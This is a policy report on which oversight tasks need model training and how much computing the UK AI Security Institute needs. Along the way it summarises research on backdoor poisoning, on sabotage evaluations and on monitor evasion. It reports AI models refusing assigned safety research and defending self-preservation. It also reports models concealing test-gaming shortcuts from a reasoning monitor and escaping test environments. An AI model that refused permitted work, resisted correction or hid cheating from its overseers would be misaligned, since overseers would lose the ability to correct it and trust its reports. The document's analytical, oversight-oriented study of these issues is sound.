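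A domestic model would have been more useful in the June withdrawal, which cut off users, but an open-weight model on British servers would have been a much cheaper fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running such models on domestically controlled infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion. At $1.30 to the pound, the cluster would take between 35 and 60 years of AISI's budget, not counting electricity or researchers.

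They also argue that a determined state can always build last year's model, because improved methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Last year's model would be adequate for much routine cyber defence, but the state would learn little from it about the new abilities that make early testing of the newest models worthwhile.

Building its own models would not have ended Britain's dependence on the United States either, because national AI programmes mostly rely on American chips, which are also subject to export controls. Having a laboratory in Britain helps little if its owner is foreign. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and according to the Telegraph, its unreleased models were among those AISI had to regain access to.

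The best argument for building a British model is that Britain could offer American officials access to it in exchange for access to American models. This would work only if the officials badly wanted to test the British model, so a cheap one would not be good enough.

A law like the EU's would have been a more direct remedy for a company's refusal, because Britain could have required Anthropic and OpenAI to let AISI test any model they sold in the country. It would have been less effective against a binding order from Washington. The companies would have faced conflicting demands, and might have left the British market rather than defy their own government. The EU has the same problem, although its larger market makes leaving more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access with the countries that produce frontier models. If the Telegraph is right that Narayan's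 lobbying brought about the reversal, diplomacy worked in October.

### Kimi K3 and testing without permission

An overseer does not need the developer's consent to test a model whose weights are public. Until the weights are published, though, testers depend on somebody else's servers, as they do with a closed model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, then still called CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

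The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

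In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is more informative. The network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a real one.

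UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. From then on, an overseer with enough hardware could fine-tune the model, study its internals and keep a copy that neither Moonshot nor a government could switch off remotely. AISI had said it would run its regular tests for open-weight models on Kimi K3 once the weights were released. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of such models, since there were reports in July that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

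An overseer that has only a model's public weights lacks its full training records. A test that starts after publication may also come too late to prevent harm, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. In AISI's cyber tests, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an overseer that tested only open models would see new dangers late.

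Even the assessment of Kimi K3 relied partly on American companies' cooperation. To compare it fairly with those companies' closed models, the two institutes needed versions with the outer safeguards disabled. With the safeguards on, the American models would have refused more of the tasks, and Kimi K3 could have looked closer to the frontier than it was.

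## Which oversight tasks require training a model, and how large a model

What an overseer's staff can learn from access to a model depends on what they are able to do with it. Premise 3 of the case for building was that an overseer can gain or keep some of what it needs only by training models at or near the frontier. This premise is easier to judge task by task, because oversight includes jobs as different as reading a server log and working out why a model learned to cheat.

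The table gives the lowest capacity level that suffices for each of nine tasks. A level suffices if staff working at it, given the access they need, can learn enough to justify a decision such as delaying a release.

| Task | Lowest level | What the work needs | When a higher level helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | 2 | An interface with safeguards off, and good scaffolding | Level 3, if the model may be underperforming on purpose |
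| Elicitation by fine-tuning | 3 | The weights, or fine-tuning on the developer's servers | – |
| Testing safeguards | 2 | Many attempts to get around them | Level 3, for open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can train away |
| Testing whether a model pursues intended goals | 2 | Realistic scenarios and the full written reasoning | Level 3, to check that the test would catch a bad model |
| Investigating incidents | 1 | Logs, and the right to question staff | Level 2, to replay the incident |
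| Checking claims about a training run | 1 | Configuration files, data records and samples of the model's work | Level 3, to test saved copies of the model or repeat a stage |
| Learning how training produces a behaviour | 3 | An open-weight model to train further | Level 4, if the behaviour starts in pre-training |
| Testing changes to pre-training data | 4 | Models that differ only in their data | Level 5, if results from small models do not carry over |
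| Forecasting the next generation | 2 | Results from successive models | Level 4, to measure how abilities grow with size |

One task requires at least level 4, and level 5 is listed only as a fallback for that task. These entries are judgements, and those for intended goals and pre-training data are the most open to dispute.

### Tasks that need only an existing model

Fine-tuning can expose a model that underperforms on purpose, and it can also show whether a dangerous ability is hidden or absent. If a developer has trained a model to withhold knowledge, the knowledge is usually still in the weights, and a little more training brings it back. Learning the material for the first time from the tester's data takes much longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred training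 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

An overseer can therefore count the training steps until the ability appears. It has to limit the training, because after enough of it the testers would be measuring what they had just taught the model. The work takes good data as well as computing power. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a widely used set of documents and questions that stand in for weapons knowledge cost over $200,000 to make.

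An incident investigator needs less technical capacity, at least at first. The investigator can check logs for what the model did and which permissions it had, and ask staff who set it up. When OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026, investigators could not have used a state-built model to find where the barrier had failed.

Level 2 becomes useful when the investigator wants to replay the event, and one replay is rarely enough. In the AISI cyber test that affected outsiders, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs (about 21%). At that rate, a single replay would probably miss the fault, while ten would have about a 90% chance of reproducing it at least once.

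### The UK institute's alignment case study

Testing whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended is harder, because a model with other goals may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI approached this problem without training a model, by examining whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

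In these simulated tests, an evaluator model played the human users and made up the results of any commands the tested model ran. AISI built on Petri, an open-source testing tool, and added an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after studying the requests the real product sends to Anthropic's servers. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one combination, the tested model has to write training data that will make it less inclined to preserve itself.

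AISI tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. It could read the three Anthropic models' full written reasoning, but not GPT-5's.

The study found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a small share of runs, and staff reviewed some of these and concluded that they were all false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, sometimes objecting that self-preservation can be valid or that an AI system should not take part in its own training. The other two models refused much less often.

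Without reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but that result is hard to interpret because AISI could not see its reasoning, where a mention would have been most likely.

AISI also checked how realistic its simulations were by showing models pairs of transcripts, one from its staff's use of Claude Code and one simulated, and asking which came from a test. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, often because the situation was so sensitive. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities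 could go unnoticed before release.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or after a trigger that their scenarios did not contain. They also tested only one way a model could cause harm. A British frontier model would not have removed any of these limits. It would also have been a poor guide to the tested models, because even the three from Anthropic differed sharply in how often they refused.

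Fine-tuning could have helped more. The team had difficulty tuning its automated judge because it had no real case of sabotage to work from. At level 3, an overseer could train an open-weight model to sabotage research occasionally, run it through the same scenarios and count how often the judge catches it. The overseer would then know roughly how much sabotage the test misses, which would make a result of "none found" far more informative.

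AISI used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator because it did best in early trials, so an Anthropic model was helping to test Anthropic's models. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with AISI's own research, once when the researcher only wanted help formatting scenario descriptions. An open-weight model trained not to refuse might avoid both problems, if it could simulate a user convincingly.

### Two studies that trained models from scratch

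Researchers cannot answer every question by studying existing models. To find out how part of the training data affected a model, they need a second model trained without that data but otherwise the same. A developer has little reason to make such a pair at full size, since it would have to pay for the training twice. AISI took part in two studies in 2025 in which researchers trained sets of smaller models for this purpose.

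In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pre-training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. A less strict filter used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This two-stage filter required less than 1% of the computation used in training.

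The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed topics and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. But it did not help when an attacker supplied the information in the prompt, and no defence in the study worked against such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

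The team also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, expecting this to strengthen the safeguard. It brought no clear benefit, and further training on those documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. A developer could have described the idea convincingly in a safety report, and an overseer who only read the report might have accepted it.

The second study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It tested whether data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data to plant a backdoor, takes more documents for a larger model. Researchers had generally assumed it would, because they thought an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, and larger models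 learn from more data.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained every version with three amounts of poisoned data, and ran each combination three times because chance affects the outcome. The poisoned data planted a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

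Roughly the same small number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Because the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, an overseer can reject a developer's argument that its dataset is too big to poison. The study did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean data weakened one of them.

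The largest model in each study took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly one three-hundredth of the example frontier run at the start of this report's cost estimates, and all 72 poisoning runs together come to about 4% of that run. Still, each of these models took well over a hundred times as much computation as a research model with one billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens.

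Researchers outside AISI led the training from scratch in both studies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the pre-training for *Deep Ignorance*, while Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks on the finished models. In the poisoning study, Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and carried out the 72 runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues.

AISI's Alexandra Souly ran most of the remaining experiments, which started from existing models. One was Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. EleutherAI has published copies of Pythia saved throughout its training, and the team took one from the halfway point and continued training it on poisoned data. The success of a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, again depended on the number of poisoned documents.

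An overseer can therefore get some of the benefits of level 4 from partners and published models. Relying on Anthropic was reasonable for a question about poisoning in general, since other researchers can repeat the experiment. It would be much less reasonable if the answer might embarrass Anthropic or delay one of its products. For questions like that, an overseer needs either to be able to train small models itself or to have a partner with no stake in the result.

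### Whether small models are large enough

A serious scientific argument for training at frontier scale is that some behaviours may appear only in large models, or only late in training. A model with a billion weights cannot sabotage research at an AI company, because it cannot do the research. It also cannot evade a monitor if it does not understand what a monitor is. If the most dangerous behaviours depend on abilities like these, experiments on small models will miss them and may make a risky training method look safe.

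The two training studies give this argument some support. The poisoning team could tell whether larger models need more poison only because it trained models of several sizes. Its largest model has 13 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues likewise leave the question of how well filtering works in larger models to future work. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing biology from the harmless texts that remain.

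Even when an oversight task requires a large model, the overseer may not have to build it. AISI, for example, studied sabotage in models that companies had already trained. To learn how a behaviour arises after pre-training, an overseer can take a large open-weight model and repeat only a later stage of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results.

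These later stages are becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power for initial training still helps. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research co-wrote it, so an outside evaluator can contribute to this science by working with developers' staff.

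An overseer that repeats a training stage on a different model may get a different result and not know why. Suppose a company finds that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other settings, but an overseer that tries the same training on an open-weight model sees deception only occasionally. The difference might come from the model's size, its earlier training data or some detail of the reward program. To find out, the overseer would need to train the company's own model.

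If a behaviour appears late in pre-training, the overseer needs saved copies from several points in the developer's run. It could test them to find out when the behaviour began, then resume training from an earlier copy with different data, as AISI did with Pythia. Repeating the last 1% of the example frontier run would take 6 × 10²² operations, about three times as many as the largest poisoning run. It would also require machines that can train the full model, so the developer's servers would be the natural place for it.

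The remaining case is changes to the data early in pre-training that affect large models differently from small ones. Premise 3 is most plausible here, but a state with one frontier model still could not test the effect of such a change. It would need at least two models, one trained with the change and one without, and preferably repeats. A public laboratory that also wanted a useful product would be under pressure to spend the money on a single, better model.

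Extending the series of small models upwards to see whether the trend holds would cost less than a frontier run. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight as in the poisoning study, would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, one-tenth of the example frontier run. If the trend broke at that size, that would be a good reason to train larger models. Neither study shows such a break.

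### Google's misplaced penalty

A training error that Google disclosed in October 2026 is a useful test of the argument from scale, because it changed a model's behavior and made the problem harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

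Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the beginning of the run and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

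The run was small and was not part of any production model, which shows that researchers could observe the effect without a new frontier pre-training run. A small run can still use a large model, though, so this does not prove that the effect would appear in a model with only a billion weights.

The danger of training a model to satisfy its monitor was also public knowledge. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had shown that a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating. OpenAI also tried rewarding the stronger model for reasoning that the monitor approved of. This helped when the training pressure was light, but under heavier pressure the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

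Google's training records would probably have been enough to detect that it was accidentally penalising the model's reasoning. The most direct evidence would be the configuration of the reward program, which determines which parts of the model's output affect the score. An inspector who knew that the reasoning should not affect the score could have found the mistake there without running anything. A description of Google's policy would not have revealed the mistake, because the policy was not to penalise reasoning.

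Samples of the model's work from early and late in the run would be the next best evidence. The inspector would have to look for shortcuts in the solutions, then check whether the reasoning mentioned them. Just searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have suggested that the model was cheating far less.

With only the finished model, the inspector might have detected silent cheating through tests, but could not have told whether it came from a misplaced penalty, the training data, or models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. To check the likely cause, an overseer could train two copies of an open-weight model, one with the penalty and one without.

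All this is easier in hindsight. A large training run produces a huge number of settings and logs, and an inspector has to know which ones matter. Records can also be incomplete. Practical experience helps with both problems, and this is probably the best evidence in the episode for having builders on the staff. But the relevant experience is setting up a reward program and watching a model exploit it, which engineers can do at level 3.

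### Forecasting the next generation

A public laboratory that built models for forecasting would have to overtake the companies to learn about the next generation of models from its own work. If it only caught up with them, it would learn about the current generation.

An overseer can instead compare successive models on the same tests and extend the trend, which is level 2 work. Trends predict average performance better than they predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. If a developer uses small training runs to predict the results of a large one, the overseer can ask for the predictions in advance and compare them with the results. After a few generations of models, the overseer would know how far to trust the predictions. Training its own series of small models would help it judge the method, though its data and techniques would still differ from the developer's.

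Much of the uncertainty about the pace of AI progress would remain even if a regulator trained its own frontier model. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. They say that shortages of data or energy could slow it, and that AI that accelerates AI research could speed it up. Google reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts. To check that claim, an overseer would need Google's internal records of how long projects take, how much computing they use and how much of the work people still do.

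The most reliable information about the next generation of models comes from those that companies have already trained but not released. If developers had to give an overseer access when training ends, instead of shortly before launch, the overseer could measure some of these models' abilities directly and would have less to forecast.

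## Public computing programmes as a basis for independent oversight

An overseer that never trains a model still needs a lot of computing power, because recent models often show what they can do only after working on a task for a long time. Several governments are building or renting computers, mainly for science and business, that could supply some of this power. The largest British machine is already big enough for most oversight work, but it is less clear who else has a claim to use it.

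### Why testing is expensive

A model working on a long task, such as breaking into a network, uses tokens as it plans, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. Testers set a limit on these tokens, called a token budget, and count the attempt as a failure if the model reaches it. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from AISI, warns that low budgets make models look less capable than they are.

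The same models were run with token budgets of different sizes. They solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

The researchers also estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete at least 80% of the time. For the best current models, the limit was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An overseer using the smaller budget would have underestimated the limit by a factor of about seven.

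Testing with low token budgets also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, progress on cyber tasks was about 60% faster at the larger budget. Extra tokens do not help on every task, and on a test of medical advice every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

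A single attempt can be cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government figure from March 2026 of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. Testing becomes expensive when testers repeat many tasks with large token budgets. Suppose they set a model 100 tasks, allow ten attempts at each, and pay $1 per million tokens. The tests would cost at most $2,500 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at most $50,000 with 50 million. Outside researchers have let a model use up to a billion tokens on one programming task. With that budget for each attempt, the tests would cost up to $1 million, a tenth of what the US government's testing centre receives in a year.

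An overseer can do only part of its computing on a public supercomputer. It can run and fine-tune open-weight models there, train small research models, and run tools such as the automated judges that read test transcripts. It cannot run a closed model there without the weights. When testers send prompts to a closed model, it runs on the developer's chips, and the overseer needs either free use or money to pay for it.

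### The main programmes

Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource, is the most relevant to oversight. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the science ministry, DSIT, promised over £1 billion to expand the programme from 21 to 420 exaflops by 2030 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Most of the present capacity is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that cost £225 million, according to Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge, replaced Dawn in 2026.

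DSIT divides the programme's computing time between general users, scientific projects that match national priorities, and two government bodies with dedicated access. These bodies are AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its capacity, but DSIT did not say what percentage either would get.

Other users apply for GPU hours, each being one hour's use of one chip. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a basic route for up to 10,000 hours over three months and a route for up to 1.4 million hours in priority areas of science. AISI has also worked with outside researchers on the machine. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* includes a project by Geodesic Research and AISI on whether science fiction can make an AI's aims diverge from human interests.

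The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and teachers time on federal supercomputers, along with cloud computing and model access donated by companies. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot started much smaller, mostly with contributions from agencies and companies. In 2025, the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. Safety was an early research theme, but grants to university researchers do not add capacity to the government's own testing centre.

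The EU's public computing programme has two tiers. The first consists of "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with support for start-ups, small firms and researchers. The EU had chosen 19 of these by October 2025. The second tier, the "gigafactories", would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each in the Commission's original plan. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) dates the call for bids to 30 July 2026, so these sites are still some way from operating.

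The EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender as calling for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The AI Office could presumably buy computing time at a gigafactory, but so could the companies it regulates.

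California's programme, CalCompute, is at the design stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" in dealing with developers. A few months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and provides for a group to design a public computing cluster. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law presents the cluster mainly as a way to widen access to computing for research and innovation, so a state official who doubted a company's safety plan would have no special right to use it.

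### What Isambard-AI could train

The earlier rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate how long a training run would take on the British machine:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.
- Useful speed ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak that the run achieves.
- Time = training compute ÷ useful speed.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that, the machine does about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second.

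The assumed peak speed is reasonable. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Japan's ABCI 3.0 computer uses 6,128 chips of the same generation and has a stated peak of 6.22 exaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which is almost exactly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaflops would imply nearly four times as much per chip, but that figure is for less precise 8-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions.

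The 40% figure is slightly optimistic. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing the resulting 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. At that rate, every time in the table would be about a fifth longer.

| Training run | Operations | GPU hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
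|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | 2.6 hours |
| All 72 models in the data-poisoning study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | 32 hours |
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | 3 days |
| 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | 32 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 1.5 years |
| A frontier run in 2026, low estimate | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 240 million | 5 years |

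The last row assumes that the 100,000-chip cluster mentioned earlier as typical for frontier work runs for 100 days at the same useful speed per chip as Isambard-AI. Newer chips are two to three times as fast, so the total could be close to 10²⁷ operations, which would take Isambard-AI more than 14 years. Developers do not generally publish these numbers, and either estimate could be several times too high or too low. Even the lower estimate would take up the machine's whole planned working life, as the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* provides for five years of funded operation, with an option for a sixth.

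The table gives only the time for a successful run. Researchers also need trial runs, and some runs fail. Training a small model on thousands of chips would also be inefficient, so in practice a team would use a few hundred chips over several days.

Memory can be as much of a constraint as speed. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Isambard-AI has 1,362 units, each with four chips and about 864 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least four units. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights needs roughly 16 bytes of memory for each one, or about 52 units in total. The real number would be higher because only part of each unit's memory is fast, but the job would still need only a modest part of the machine. Isambard-AI is therefore large enough for work at levels 3 and 4 on some of the biggest open models.

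Isambard-AI could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks, so Britain now has a public machine capable of training a leading open model of December 2024. But it is falling further behind the frontier. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in April that the machine had the same number of chips as at its launch (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the planned twentyfold expansion happens, the British programme in 2030 will have about as much computing power, spread over several sites, as the 100,000-chip cluster in the table. At that rate of growth, a leading model would by then cost between 16 and 150 times as much as one does today.

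### How independent a public computer is

A publicly funded computer can still depend on foreign suppliers. In *AI Research Resource*, the government lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners, all of them American companies. Isambard-AI has Nvidia chips in an HPE system, while Zenith comes from AMD and Dell. DSIT wants a range of suppliers to avoid relying too heavily on any one. That protects Britain if one company raises its prices or falls behind, but an American export ban could apply to all five.

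Such a ban would take effect slowly, however, because chips already in Bristol would keep working. The damage would come later, from missing spare parts and cancelled expansions. By contrast, when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign users lost access without warning. Owning foreign chips therefore makes an overseer much less vulnerable than relying on a foreign company's model, at least for the few years before the chips need replacing.

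Rented computing is easier to withdraw than computing the government owns. DSIT plans to combine its own supercomputers with commercial cloud services, and the programme opened a call for cloud access in July 2026. Of the three largest cloud companies, Google develops frontier models itself, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. An overseer could end up testing a company's model on computers owned by that company or one of its major shareholders.

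Encryption and contract terms can limit what the owner of the computers sees. But the owner would still know when the overseer rented many chips, and could guess that a major test was under way. It could also refuse to renew the contract. The American pilot is similarly exposed because it relies partly on gifts. At the launch, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on subjects including safety.

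DSIT is also considering partnerships in which private companies would design, build and possibly operate new machines. An operator's staff may be able to read what is stored on a machine, which matters if an overseer uses it for a model without safeguards or for unpublished findings about a rival of the operator. DSIT has said that AISI's computing should be in "trusted environments", which would rule out some of these partnerships if DSIT keeps to it.

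Demand from other users is a more immediate constraint. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that applicants to the scheme for start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in its first three months. All of Isambard-AI's chips, running continuously for a year, provide about 48 million. Applicants ask for more than they expect to get, so the total overstates their need, but the government responded by doubling the start-ups' allocation. Some applicants want to build frontier models. If they succeed, AISI will be sharing a computer with companies whose models it may need to test.

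Ministers have the final say over who gets time. According to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, DSIT allocates it, free to researchers and for a fee to businesses that it approves. DSIT also set up the Sovereign AI Unit, whose early projects included partnerships with the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere. DSIT was therefore working with a developer that AISI tests while also controlling AISI's computing. AISI's dedicated access is promised in a policy paper, and a minister could give start-ups more time without changing the law.

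AISI is part of the government and ministers already set its budget, so this makes it only slightly more dependent on them. It would matter more for a regulator that is supposed to make decisions ministers dislike, such as delaying a launch by a company they hope will invest in the country. That regulator would need its computing time guaranteed by statute or by a contract that ministers could not easily end.

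### Whether a reserved share would be enough

It is fair to object that public computing programmes are for industry and science, not a basis for oversight. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that consultants who evaluated the British programme found 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects. A companion study estimated that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns six pounds for every pound spent. Oversight does badly by that measure because its main benefit is accidents that do not happen. When capacity runs short, officials who have to show an economic return will find it easier to cut computing time for testers than for start-ups.

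Capacity may soon run short. Salmon adds that it was sufficient during the period the consultants studied, but that they already saw signs of demand nearing the limit as the start-up scheme grew.

An overseer needs only a small part of such a machine. An illustrative 5% share of Isambard-AI would give AISI about 2.4 million GPU hours a year. The whole data-poisoning study would use about 7% of this, and training a model with 70 billion weights would use about 17%. The rest would be plenty for fine-tuning open-weight models and running them through long cyber tests. A few per cent of one national machine is therefore enough computing for levels 3 and 4, and for level 2 tests of open models. Level 2 tests of closed models still depend on the developers' servers.

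The low cost of renting also weakens the case for a public machine. At the $2 rental price used earlier, 2.4 million GPU hours would cost about $4.8 million, or under 6% of AISI's annual budget, so AISI could afford to rent them from a commercial provider. The main benefits of a public machine are confidentiality and protection against a provider with a stake in the results.

Timing may matter more than the size of the share. An overseer often receives a model only a few weeks before its release, or may need to react within days when a developer publishes powerful weights. Spread evenly over the year, a 5% share provides about 46,000 GPU hours a week, enough to train three models with 13 billion weights but not to examine a very large model in depth. If AISI could instead take 30% of the machine for two weeks and use less later, it would have about 550,000 hours for that period and still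 have more than three-quarters of its annual share left. This would interrupt other users' work, so the right to do it needs to be in the rules before an urgent case arises.

A 5% share would not make AISI a frontier developer, because a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would use the entire share for 29 years.

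## Expert staff, contracted laboratories and private auditors

A reserved share of a supercomputer is of little use without people who know what to run on it and how to read the results. According to premise 3, an overseer can gain or keep some of that knowledge only by training frontier models. Hiring people who have already trained such models, or paying an outside organisation that employs such people, would cost much less than training one.

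### What builders know, and for how long

Some of the knowledge is tacit: people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Suppose a team gives a new model 50 network-attack tasks and it completes four. A newcomer might report that the model is weak. An experienced tester reads the failed attempts and notices that the model often described the right attack, then sent its commands in a slightly wrong format and stopped. A model that can describe an attack that well can usually carry it out, so she suspects the scaffolding. She rewrites it, and the model completes 22 tasks. A checklist might not have covered this fault, and she may find it hard to explain what first made her doubt the score.

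Much of that skill comes from testing, but building models can help. Developers often train models to use tools with a particular format for commands, and an engineer who has run such training would suspect a format mismatch sooner. Fine-tuning an existing model, which is level 3 work, is enough to learn this.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to hire people with this kind of experience but evidently does not insist on it for every post. In April 2025, it listed knowledge of frontier model training among its selection criteria for a research post. *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advert for staff who attack models' safeguards, asks for hands-on research experience with language models, "such as training, fine-tuning, evaluation, or safety research".

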